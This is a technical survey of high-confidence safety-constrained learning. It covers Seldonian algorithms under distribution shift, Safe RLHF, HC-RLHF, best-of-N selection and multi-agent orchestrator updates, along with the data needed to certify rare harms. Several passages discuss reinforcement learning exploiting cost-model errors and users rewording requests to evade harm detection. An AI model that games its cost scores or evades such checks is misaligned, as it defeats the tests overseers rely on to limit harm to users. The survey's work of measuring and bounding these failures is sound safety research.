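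The second test used a diabetes simulator in which the patient's insulin sensitivity varied over time, with a baseline treatment that was nearly optimal for the first day. This test was harder because the policies' performance did not have to follow the kind of curve SPIN assumes. SPIN still kept its failure rate near 5 percent, while the ordinary method failed much more often. Both methods improved treatment by similar amounts on average, because the ordinary method sometimes found better policies than SPIN but also deployed harmful ones.

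The method does not cover sudden changes, such as a new sensor or damage to a robot. It also assumes that the policy's own actions do not cause the drift. That assumption would be false if, for example, months of high insulin doses gradually made a patient less sensitive to insulin.

### A different population

Sudden changes are easier to handle when researchers can observe what changed. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives the example of a study that moves from one hospital to another halfway through. If the patients at the second hospital are older, researchers can give more weight to the older patients in the earlier data. This works only if they know, or can detect, what kind of change occurred.

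Giguere and colleagues used the same idea to build a Seldonian method for cases where no data from the new population are available yet. The method addresses what they call *demographic shift*, in which the proportions of different groups change but the distribution of everything else within each group stays the same.

Suppose a model predicts which applicants will succeed at university, and the user wants it to be wrong about at most 20 percent of them. It is wrong about 10 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The training data are 70 percent A and 30 percent B, so the overall error rate is 16 percent and the model is acceptable. If next year's applicants are 40 percent A and 60 percent B, the error rate will be 22 percent, even though the model's accuracy for each group has not changed.

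Giguere and colleagues' algorithm, Shifty, corrects for this by multiplying each record by a weight:

$$\phi(t) = \frac{\text{share of group } t \text{ after deployment}}{\text{share of group } t \text{ in the data}}$$

Here the weights are 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for A and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for B. The weighted error rate in the old data is 22 percent, so the safety test rejects the model. If a constraint covers only some people, such as women who would not succeed, Shifty uses the groups' shares among those people. Like importance sampling for policies, the method cannot make up for missing evidence, so it cannot be used to assess how the model treats a group with nobody in the training data.

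A user who does not know the future shares can give a range for each. Shifty then finds the mix within those ranges that gives the highest upper bound on $g'$, and returns the model only if that bound is acceptable. If group B could make up between 20 and 45 percent of applicants, the highest error rate is 19 percent, and the model passes with enough data. If B's share could reach 60 percent, the model fails. A wider range is therefore safer but makes No Solution Found more likely.

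Weighting also makes estimates noisier. In this example, each error can now count for up to 2 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's bound needs four times as much data for the same margin. Giguere and colleagues used t bounds, which need less data but make their version quasi-Seldonian.

The first experiment with Shifty used US census records of Black and White people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints concerned race, while the proportions of men and women changed. A second experiment used the Brazilian student records from the 2019 *Science* paper, with constraints on sex and a change in racial proportions. Models from earlier algorithms, including Seldonian ones, sometimes broke their constraints after the shift, but Shifty's did not. With enough data, Shifty was as accurate as the other methods, and it rarely returned No Solution Found.

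These experiments show that the correction works when its assumption is true. Giguere and colleagues created each new population by resampling the old records, so behaviour within each group could not change as it can in real populations. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses data from US states to show how an income classifier trained on 2014 records may become less accurate and less fair by 2018. The paper bounds how much unfairness can grow under any change up to a given size, whatever its cause, but someone still has to say how large the change could be.

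Another later method changes the training data to suit the new population. In an experiment reported in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023), it produced fairer models than Shifty, with similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact future distribution. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that Shifty chooses among models trained on the original data. A Seldonian algorithm could use a better way of finding candidates and keep its guarantee, which depends only on the final test.

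### Effects that appear after deployment

A solution can also change people's lives in ways that the original data do not record. A bank's predictions about who will repay a loan affect who receives one, which may affect applicants' savings years later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier can satisfy a fairness definition at the time of the decision and still leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

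Their algorithm, ELF, uses records of what happened after an earlier classifier's predictions. The user chooses a measure of later well-being $I$, such as an applicant's savings rate two years after the decision, and a minimum average $\tau$ for a group:

$$g(\theta) = \tau - \mathbb{E}[I \mid \text{group}, \theta]$$

ELF treats each prediction as a policy's action and uses importance sampling to estimate the new classifier's effect. Because each person receives only one decision, the importance weights do not multiply over time. The method still requires the old classifier to have made its predictions partly at random.

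Suppose the old classifier approved half of a group's applications. Two years later, people who received loans were saving 3 percent of their income, because many struggled with repayments, and people who were refused were saving 5 percent. The average was 4 percent. A new classifier would approve 80 percent of applications, which gives the approved cases a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the refused cases a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated average is

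$$\tfrac12(1.6 \times 3) + \tfrac12(0.4 \times 5) = 3.4 \text{ percent}$$

If the bank requires savings of at least 4 percent, the new classifier is unacceptable, even though it might bring the group's approval rate closer to everyone else's.

This calculation assumes that a prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. The assumption is reasonable for one loan but less reasonable for thousands. If a new classifier approved many more mortgages in one town, house prices there might rise, and the old records would have no data on how the rise affected people's savings.

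Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, using classifiers that predicted who would have a full-time job. They set two constraints: later well-being had to be no lower than under the old classifier for Black people, and likewise for White people. Each constraint had a permitted failure probability of 10 percent. In 500 trials at each amount of data, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. Ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforced other fairness definitions always broke at least one. ELF needed more data than most of them. It returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, but returned one in 91 percent of trials with 4,096.

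Weber and colleagues used an artificial measure of well-being, however. They computed it by adding random noise to a multiple of the prediction, so people predicted to have a job scored higher on average, whether or not the prediction was right. On average, the constraint therefore required only that the new classifier predict jobs at least as often as the old one for each race. The other methods were not given this requirement, so their failures are weak evidence of how they would affect real lives.

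Weber and colleagues acknowledge that ELF's guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the data were collected. This condition is especially hard to meet when effects are delayed. A bank that measures savings two years after a decision must use decisions that are at least two years old, and measuring well-being after ten years requires decisions that are at least ten years old. Weber and colleagues leave guarantees that allow for such change to future work.

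### Running the algorithm repeatedly

Even in an unchanging world, $\delta$ limits the probability of failure for only one run. Suppose a company runs a Seldonian algorithm $k$ times, with new safety data each time. By the union bound,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unacceptable solution}) \le \min\{1, k\delta\}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound on the probability of returning at least one unacceptable solution reaches 100 percent after 20 runs, so there is no longer any guarantee that every solution was acceptable. A company that updates its policy every month would reach 20 runs in less than two years.

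A company that knows the number of runs in advance can use $\delta/k$ for each. Otherwise it can give run $j$ a share of

$$\delta_j = \frac{\delta}{j(j+1)}$$

The shares of $\delta$ assigned to the runs add up to at most $\delta$, however many runs there are. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first run gets 0.025 and the twentieth gets about 0.00012. With Hoeffding's bound, the twentieth run needs only about three times as much data as a single run at 0.05.

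Sometimes the user wants to keep testing the same candidate as data arrive and stop as soon as it passes. Each look is another chance for an error, so ordinary bounds would fail too often. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds $U_1, U_2, \dots$ that hold at every sample size at once:

$$\Pr\big(g(\theta_c) \le U_m \text{ for every } m\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The user can look after every record and stop at any time, and the total chance of wrongly accepting the candidate stays at or below $\delta$. One simple way to build such a sequence is to use Hoeffding's bound with the shares above, giving the bound at sample size $m$ an error probability of $\delta/(m(m+1))$:

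$$U_m = \bar Z_m + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(m(m+1)/\delta\big)}{2m}}$$

For values with a range of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, testing after every record gives a margin of 0.091 at 1,024 records, compared with 0.038 for a single planned test. Testing only when the number of records doubles, at 2, 4, 8 and so on, reduces the margin to 0.061. More refined confidence sequences can give smaller margins.

Each new candidate needs a new sequence with its own share of $\delta$, and safety data that were not used to find it. SPIN reuses old safety data anyway, because using only new data would slow progress. Chandak and colleagues argue from their simulations that the resulting error can be negligible compared with the error from ignoring change.

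Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove a guarantee for reusing test data under a restriction. They study language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions and deploy a rewrite only if it passes a test. The same test data can serve many decisions if the program proposing the rewrites receives only a pass or fail result for each one. These results carry little information, especially when passes are rare, so the proposals can adapt to the test data in only a limited number of ways, and a union bound can cover them all. For up to $T$ proposals and $k$ passes, this adds about $k\ln(T+1)$ to the logarithm in the bound. With 100 proposals, five passes and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm grows from about 3 to about 26, so the test needs roughly nine times as much data as a single test. Collecting a separate data set for each proposal would take at least 100 times as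 much data as a single test.

Losses can add up as well as errors. If a test allows each new version to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the current one at some task, ten updates could make the system 20 points worse, even if every test is correct. Hamm and Zhang show that comparing each version with the original, or with the best level so far, prevents this. The total loss then stays within the tolerance plus twice the largest estimation error, however many updates the system accepts.

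In 30 trials, a language model edited its own prompt. When the test checked only the average score, the score for some category of task fell in 13 trials while the average rose. None of these losses appeared in the final prompt, so a user who checked only the end result would have missed them. When the test also compared every category with its starting level or its best level, no trial had such a loss. The same danger applies to safe policy improvement methods that permit a small loss in each round.

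Each policy update may also invalidate earlier tests. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a safety threshold calibrated under one control policy may not hold for the next, because the new policy leads the system into different situations. The paper adds a margin for the largest effect the policy change could have. Importance sampling can also correct for a change of policy, but only if the environment responds to each action as it did before.

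### Corrupted records

The data may also misrepresent the past. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) shows that even one corrupted record can invalidate the guarantees of several Seldonian methods. It also proposes an algorithm that remains safe with high probability if the user knows an upper limit on the number of corrupted records.

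## Safety constraints for language models

A language model that answers questions is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. Its safety is easier to test than the insulin policy's in one respect, because a developer can have the model answer thousands of test prompts in private, where a bad answer harms nobody. The test might seem to need far more data, though, because the model has billions of adjustable numbers, whereas the insulin policy had two settings.

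### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers commonly refine language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first train the model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, relates scores to preferences by

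$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, people should prefer it about 88 percent of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

A single score works badly when people want two different things from an answer. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Raters agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared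 with 62 percent when they gave one overall ranking.

Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harm rankings, with higher costs for more harmful answers. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, not the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore used the safety labels to add terms to the cost model's training loss that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

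Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

$R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost and $d$ is a margin that the developer sets. During training, the software raises the penalty on cost when the average cost is too high and lowers it otherwise. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones gave worse results than the adjustable penalty.

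After three rounds of Safe RLHF on the Alpaca-7B model, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent. Automatic tuning removes one objection to penalties, but Safe RLHF has no final test that limits the chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint.

Training a language model only for helpfulness can also make it less harmful. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained this way beat its starting model on harmlessness in 61 percent of comparisons. The model trained with Safe RLHF did so in 77 percent, and the one trained with the paper's own method in 82 percent.

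### HC-RLHF step by step

In 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues, including Thomas, added a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF (the HC stands for "high-confidence"), appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The user chooses a limit $\tau$ on the average cost, so $g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau$. With the reward and cost models already trained, the algorithm follows the usual candidate-and-test design:

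1. Divide the prompts into candidate prompts and safety prompts.
2. Train the language model on the candidate prompts to maximise reward, under a pessimistic limit on cost.
3. Have the trained model answer the safety prompts, and score each answer with the cost model.
4. Compute an upper t bound on the average cost.
5. Return the model if the bound is at or below $\tau$. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

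The pessimistic limit in step 2 is

$$\hat\mu_C + K(\delta)\,\hat\sigma_C \le \tau, \qquad K(\delta) = 4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B} + 2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

$\hat\mu_C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs during training, $B$ is the number of answers in each training step, and $n_s$ is the number of safety prompts. The last term is the doubled prediction of the safety test that the 2019 regression algorithm used. The other term allows for noise in small batches. The designers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

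(In step 5, the published pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of $\tau$, which is correct only when $\tau = 0$.)

The experiments used $\delta = 0.1$ and 4,000 safety prompts. If each training step uses 128 answers, as the reported settings suggest, the training margin $K(\delta)$ is about 0.50 standard deviations, while the safety test's margin is 0.020. With a standard deviation of 10, training would aim for an average cost 5 points below the limit, and the test would require an average only 0.2 points below it. A model that meets its training target should therefore almost always pass the test.

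HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian because its t bound relies on an approximation. With 4,000 answers, the approximation should be good unless a few extreme scores dominate the average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also give a version that uses Hoeffding's bound, which requires scores with known limits.

### Why importance sampling drops out

The test needs no importance weights because the answers come from the candidate itself. If the test reused old answers from another model, each answer's weight would be a product of one ratio per *token*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the average squared ratio were only 1.05 per token, the mean squared weight for a 200-token answer would be $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, compared with 141 in the ten-step example.

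The test's margin depends on $\delta$, the number of safety prompts and the spread of the costs, not on the size of the model. A model with three billion parameters therefore needs no more safety prompts than one with two parameters if their costs vary equally. In the insulin experiment, by contrast, ten settings would have required decades of records.

This advantage exists only because the cost model can score new answers immediately, and it scores only the text, not what a reader does with it. The test also treats each pair of prompt and answer separately. In a conversation, later prompts depend on earlier answers, so a new language model changes the prompts it will receive. Dai and colleagues list this restriction to single exchanges among the limitations of Safe RLHF.

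Later work has addressed conversations and safety during training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a model's use as a continuing series of interactions and proves that its training algorithms converge to the best solution. HC-RLHF tests only the finished model, whereas *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every model used during training, including those used only to collect feedback, to satisfy the harmlessness constraints with high probability.

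### How often HC-RLHF passed and failed

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to three models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They first trained each model on the Alpaca collection of example answers, then built the reward and cost models from a public data set with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmfulness.

They measured the failure rate on the smallest model, with $\tau = 0$ and $\delta = 0.1$. In each of 30 trials, they drew a training set of 1,000 by resampling their data, ran the algorithm, and checked the result on a large separate set. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on the separate set.

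If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent trials would produce no failures about 4 percent of the time, so the result barely supports the promised limit. The trials were also not fully independent, because the training sets came from the same data. The trials show that training under the pessimistic limit works well here, but since no candidate was unsafe, they provide no evidence about how reliably the test would reject an unsafe one.

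A second experiment varied the limit for LLaMA3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 more for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF met only the first three. The authors acknowledge that a single trial is not enough to estimate a failure rate. They argue that the important difference is that a user of Safe RLHF cannot reliably know in advance which limits it will meet.

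They also had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, compare answers from the two methods:

| Model | Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Sensitive topics, overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
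| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Sensitive topics, overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but the one in harmlessness is less certain. If the two methods were equally harmless, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 10 percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

The safety test cannot have caused these differences, since it only accepts or rejects a finished model. The lower harm probably comes from the stricter limit during training, which a developer could also apply to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF also trains with REINFORCE, whereas Safe RLHF uses proximal policy optimization, and this may help explain the gain in helpfulness.

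### What the test certifies

HC-RLHF limits the probability of returning a language model whose average cost exceeds $\tau$. A learned cost model assigns the costs, and the average is over one distribution of prompts. This does not guarantee that every answer is harmless. In the experiments, the cost model still classified roughly 1 to 3 percent of HC-RLHF's answers as harmful.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes prompts follow the same distribution in training and in use. They warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, and that users may reword requests to evade detection. They leave both problems to future work.

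If prompts that provoke harmful answers become more common, the average cost rises and can exceed the limit, even if no new kinds of prompt appear. A developer who could predict the new proportions could reweight the test prompts to match, as Shifty does for demographic groups. Reweighting would not help with harmful requests worded in a way that appears nowhere in the test prompts.

Averages can also hide rare harms, and a direct successor to HC-RLHF takes up this problem. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the starting model. Ideally, the new model would have a lower or equal cost at every quantile, from the least harmful answers to the most harmful. Their method, RAD, uses a looser constraint:

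$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\}\,dq \ge \kappa$$

$Q_\theta(q)$ is the cost below which a fraction $q$ of the new model's answers fall, $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the starting model, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement, which was 10 in the experiments.

This formula adds up the improvements and leaves out any quantiles that get worse. If costs fell by 20 across the lower nine-tenths of the distribution and rose by 50 in the worst tenth, the integral would be 18 and the constraint would hold, even though the worst answers had become worse. The paper's theorem therefore guarantees a lower risk only if the quantiles that get worse do so by less than $\kappa$ in total. Chittepu and colleagues report that this total usually approaches zero as training proceeds. Users can also give the highest costs more weight, and the example would violate the constraint if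 all the weight were on the worst tenth.

Several versions of RAD, trained on Qwen2.5-3B, gave answers that the cost model classed as safe 88 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the weighting, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini judged one version that emphasises high costs less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28 percent of prompts and more harmful on 20 percent. The unweighted version did no better than Safe RLHF. RAD measures harm in more detail than HC-RLHF, but it does not limit the probability of failure because it has no safety test on held-out prompts.

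The same experiments show why No Solution Found may be a poor outcome for a language model. The cost model classified only 55 percent of the starting model's answers as safe. A developer who returned to the starting model after a failed test would satisfy the Seldonian definition but would still be using a model that often gives harmful answers.

### A low cost score is not the same as a harmless answer

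The cost model makes mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' tests, cost models correctly classified 85 to 96 percent of answers as safe or harmful, and picked the more harmful of two answers 70 to 76 percent of the time.

Some of the errors may come from sensitivity to particular words. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer says that it can't be done without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this answer as harmful, with a score of 0.80, and did the same, with a score of 0.70, for a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A harmful answer without such words may get a low score. These examples do not show how common the errors are.

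Pandit and colleagues also object to training a cost model on rankings. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. Dai and colleagues collected three to six answers per prompt, and six answers produce 15 comparisons and 6 labels. Even if all six are harmless, the rankings require some to score higher than others, which can push a harmless answer's score above zero. Pandit and colleagues construct a case with five answers in which this happens.

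HC-RLHF is more vulnerable to this problem because its cost model is fitted only to the rankings. Adding 5 points to every score would not change the differences between scores, so the model would fit the rankings equally well. The data therefore do not determine what a score of zero means, although the experiments treat zero as the boundary of harm. A user could avoid this by requiring the new model's average cost to be lower than the starting model's on the same prompts. Any constant added to the scores would then cancel, as it does when the insulin constraint compares a new policy with the baseline.

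Training can also exploit the cost model's errors. Reinforcement learning searches for answers with low cost scores, and some answers score low only because the cost model is wrong about them. The safety test accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but it uses the same cost model, so it repeats these errors.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the ranking-based cost model with a classifier trained on safe and harmful labels. The classifier matched human judgements about 92 percent of the time, and people preferred the resulting language model to the alternatives in about 60 percent of comparisons. By contrast, Dai and colleagues had found that harmlessness improved much less when they used a safety classifier's score as the training signal than when they used their combined cost model.

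A Seldonian algorithm could search with whichever cost model produces the best candidates, then use human labels of the answers to the safety prompts for the safety test. For a test the size of HC-RLHF's, people would have to label 4,000 answers for each candidate. The guarantee would then apply to harm as those people judge it, which still depends on how they interpret the labelling rules.

Pandit and colleagues use "certifiable" in their title to mean a different kind of guarantee. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the best possible solution to their penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$. In practice they use a moderate penalty without checking that it is large enough, and training may not find the best solution. They do not test the finished model with a confidence bound.

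### Choosing how many answers to sample

Developers can also exploit a faulty score without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model produces $N$ answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. With one of the scoring programs, the chosen answer's score kept rising as $N$ increased, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. A larger $N$ makes it more likely that the program will overrate a wrong answer and pick it.

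Their safety test therefore uses real outcomes, such as whether an answer was correct or whether a user liked it. A company may know the outcome only for the one answer it showed each user. It can easily generate new answers, but it cannot learn how past users would have reacted to them. In that case, the test again requires importance sampling.

Best-of-N sampling makes the weights unusually simple. Let $F$ be the fraction of the model's answers to a prompt that score lower than the recorded answer. If ties are negligible, the weight of the recorded answer is

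$$w = N F^{N-1}$$

With $N = 8$, an answer that beats 90 percent of the others has a weight of about 3.8, and one that beats half has a weight of about 0.06. The algorithm estimates $F$ by generating and scoring more answers, so it does not need the answers' probabilities, which many companies do not disclose.

The weight cannot exceed $N$, however long the answer is. Its mean square is $N^2/(2N-1)$, or about 4.3 for $N = 8$ and 128 for $N = 256$, so a large $N$ still requires much more data. In simulations with a doubly robust estimate, the 95 percent confidence interval was almost nine times as wide for $N = 256$ as for $N = 8$.

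The algorithm chooses $N$ from a fixed list of values. For each value, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over $N = 1$, which means using the model's first answer, and the bounds hold simultaneously. It picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound if that bound is above zero, and otherwise keeps $N = 1$. Like the insulin algorithm, it tests all the candidates on its list on the same data and falls back on the baseline. The method is quasi-Seldonian because its no-harm guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

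Schweisthal and colleagues tested three language models, with 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems. They examined harmful choices of $N$ most closely for Qwen3.5-4B, with the scoring program that gave misleading ratings. Always using $N = 256$ often reduced accuracy. Picking the $N$ with the highest estimated accuracy did so less often, and the rule based on lower bounds did so least often. A choice of $N$ counts as harmful here if its average outcome is lower than the original model's, so a company that wanted to limit dangerous answers would have to record whether each answer is dangerous as the outcome.

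### Updating a team of agents

Some systems divide a task among several language models. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a program called an orchestrator, which decides at each step which model to call next, which earlier results that model may read, and when to stop. Their method, IAPO, changes only the orchestrator and tests each update before accepting it:

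1. Run the current orchestrator on training tasks, and use the results to prepare several candidate updates.
2. Run the current orchestrator again to collect fresh validation data.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on each candidate's improvement.
4. Accept the candidate with the highest bound if it is above zero. Otherwise keep the current orchestrator and stop.

The bounds hold for all the candidates at once. Round $k$ has an error probability of $\delta/2^k$, so the total over any number of rounds is at most $\delta$.

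Importance sampling lets the developers test every candidate on one set of validation runs instead of running each candidate directly. The weights stay manageable because they depend only on the orchestrator's choices. The other models stay the same, so the probabilities of the text they write cancel, as the teammates' probabilities do in Zorzi and colleagues' method. The basic version of IAPO also limits how much each choice's probability can change. With a limit of 25 percent, the largest possible weight after five choices is $1.25^5$, or about 3, compared with 32 if each probability could double.

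Liu and Xiong tested the method in 6,000 validation runs on small problems where they could calculate each update's exact effect, and it never accepted a harmful update. They also trained orchestrators for five sets of questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 8,000 validation runs for each test. The orchestrators were at least as accurate as the best of 15 published systems while using a similar amount of computation.

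These results depend on the search for candidates as well as the safety test. IAPO looks for pairs of choices that help only in combination, such as writing a program and then calling a tool that tests and repairs it. A version without this feature was 17 percentage points less accurate on one set of programming tasks, even though it used the same safety test.

The guarantee in the five benchmark experiments was easy to satisfy because the baseline orchestrator chose at random. The guarantee also applied to a combined score, which was accuracy minus a penalty for the tokens that the models processed. At the higher of the two penalties, saving about 3,300 tokens per task would offset a 10-point fall in accuracy, so an update could pass the test while making answers less accurate. The user would need a separate constraint on accuracy to rule that out, and another to limit harm.

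## Rare harms and harms that are hard to measure

A Seldonian algorithm can limit a harm only if someone can score it from the data. The algorithms in the 2019 supplement by Thomas and colleagues need a score for each case or history. Even when a user types in a formula, each average in the formula needs such a score.

Some harms of insulin treatment cannot be measured from one day's data. Thomas and colleagues cite medical research which found that severe hypoglycaemia can triple a person's five-year mortality, and that repeated moderate episodes make it harder to notice the next one. The algorithm scores each day separately, so its scores cannot include a death years later or a loss of awareness that builds up over many days. They therefore scored low blood sugar, which a sensor measures immediately.

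Records can also miss a harm that did occur. A patient without a sensor might fail to notice a fifth of all episodes. If episodes occur on 10 percent of days, the records show 8 percent, and the treatment appears to meet a limit of 9 percent. A comparison with the baseline policy is more reliable. If both policies' records miss the same fifth, the difference between them shrinks but keeps its sign. But the comparison fails if the new policy moves episodes from the afternoon to the night, when the patient sleeps through them.

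False alarms matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a scoring program wrongly flags one harmless case in 100, even a perfectly safe policy cannot meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. Learned cost models, with error rates of several percent, are far too inaccurate for such a limit.

### Asimov's first law as a test case

Thomas and colleagues motivate the framework with the example of a user who wants a robot to obey Asimov's first law, which they paraphrase as a rule that a robot may not harm a human. The paper has no robot experiments, but we can still work out what a Seldonian version would need.

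The data would be records of the robot working near people under an existing controller. Importance sampling would require that controller to vary its actions at random, which would put those people at risk. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so the importance weights for a whole shift would be useless. The alternatives are to test the new controller in a simulator, in which case the guarantee covers only the simulator, or to test it near people before anyone knows that it is safe.

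The score is easier, because the user could give −1 to any shift in which someone near the robot is injured and 0 to every other shift. Asimov's full law, quoted in a Stanford News (2019) article about the method, also forbids a robot to allow harm "through inaction". The same score covers this if it counts every injury, whatever the cause, because a controller that fails to catch a falling patient then scores worse than one that succeeds. But injuries unrelated to the robot add noise, so the test needs more data.

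If the baseline is an existing controller that injures someone in 1 shift out of 10,000, a requirement to do no worse permits that rate to continue. A switched-off robot used as the baseline injures nobody, but it provides no data and allows harm through inaction.

The user could set an absolute limit instead, but it could not be zero, because no finite number of harmless shifts can prove that the injury rate is zero. Thomas and colleagues say in their 2017 preprint that it is generally impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The framework can therefore only offer a weaker guarantee, such as 95 percent confidence that the robot injures people in at most 1 shift out of 10,000. Thomas told Stanford News that the field was still far from guaranteeing Asimov's laws.

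### How many cases a rare harm takes

Even that weaker rule requires a lot of data. (The figures in the rest of this discussion of sample sizes, and in the examples of the t bound, are original calculations, not published results.) If a policy causes harm at a rate above $p$, the chance that $m$ independent cases contain no harm is less than $(1-p)^m$. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

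$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p$ equal to 1 in 10,000, the test needs about 30,000 cases, all of them harmless. This is the *exact binomial bound*, which works for any harm that either occurs or does not. The more general bounds need more data:

| Bound | Harmless cases needed to certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 30,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 86,000 |
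| Hoeffding | 150 million |

A safe policy can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harm is half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of causing no harm in 30,000 cases. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. A test that allows one harmful case needs about 47,000 cases.

All of these cases must come from the candidate policy. One patient who provides one history a day would take 82 years to provide 30,000. If the records come from the baseline policy and only a quarter of the days fall within the candidate's range of settings, as in the insulin experiment, this would take almost 330 years. Pooling 1,000 patients would provide 30,000 days in a month, but the guarantee would then apply to the average patient, and days from the same patient are not independent.

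Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. Suppose the baseline causes harm in 1 case out of 10,000 and a new policy would halve that rate. A test of the difference needs about 160,000 cases under each policy to have a 50% chance of certifying the improvement.

Language models can produce this many cases quickly. The safety test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used 4,000 prompts. If all 4,000 answers had been harmless, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would have been about 1 in 1,300. A developer could generate 30,000 answers instead, but someone would have to judge them accurately. Even at a certified rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answers a million requests a day could give 100 harmful answers a day.

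Rare harms also weaken the search for a candidate. If no solution produces the harm on the candidate data, the data give no evidence that one solution is safer than another. The search then picks the solution with the highest estimated objective, and any information about the harm has to come from the safety test.

### Why the t bound fails

A t bound makes rare harms look much easier to certify than they are. Suppose a policy harms 1 percent of people, the user's limit is 0.5 percent, and the safety test has 100 cases. The chance that none of them contains a harm is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. In that event every score is zero, so the average and the standard deviation are both zero. The t bound is then

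$$0 + \frac{0}{\sqrt{100}}\,t_{0.95,\,99} = 0$$

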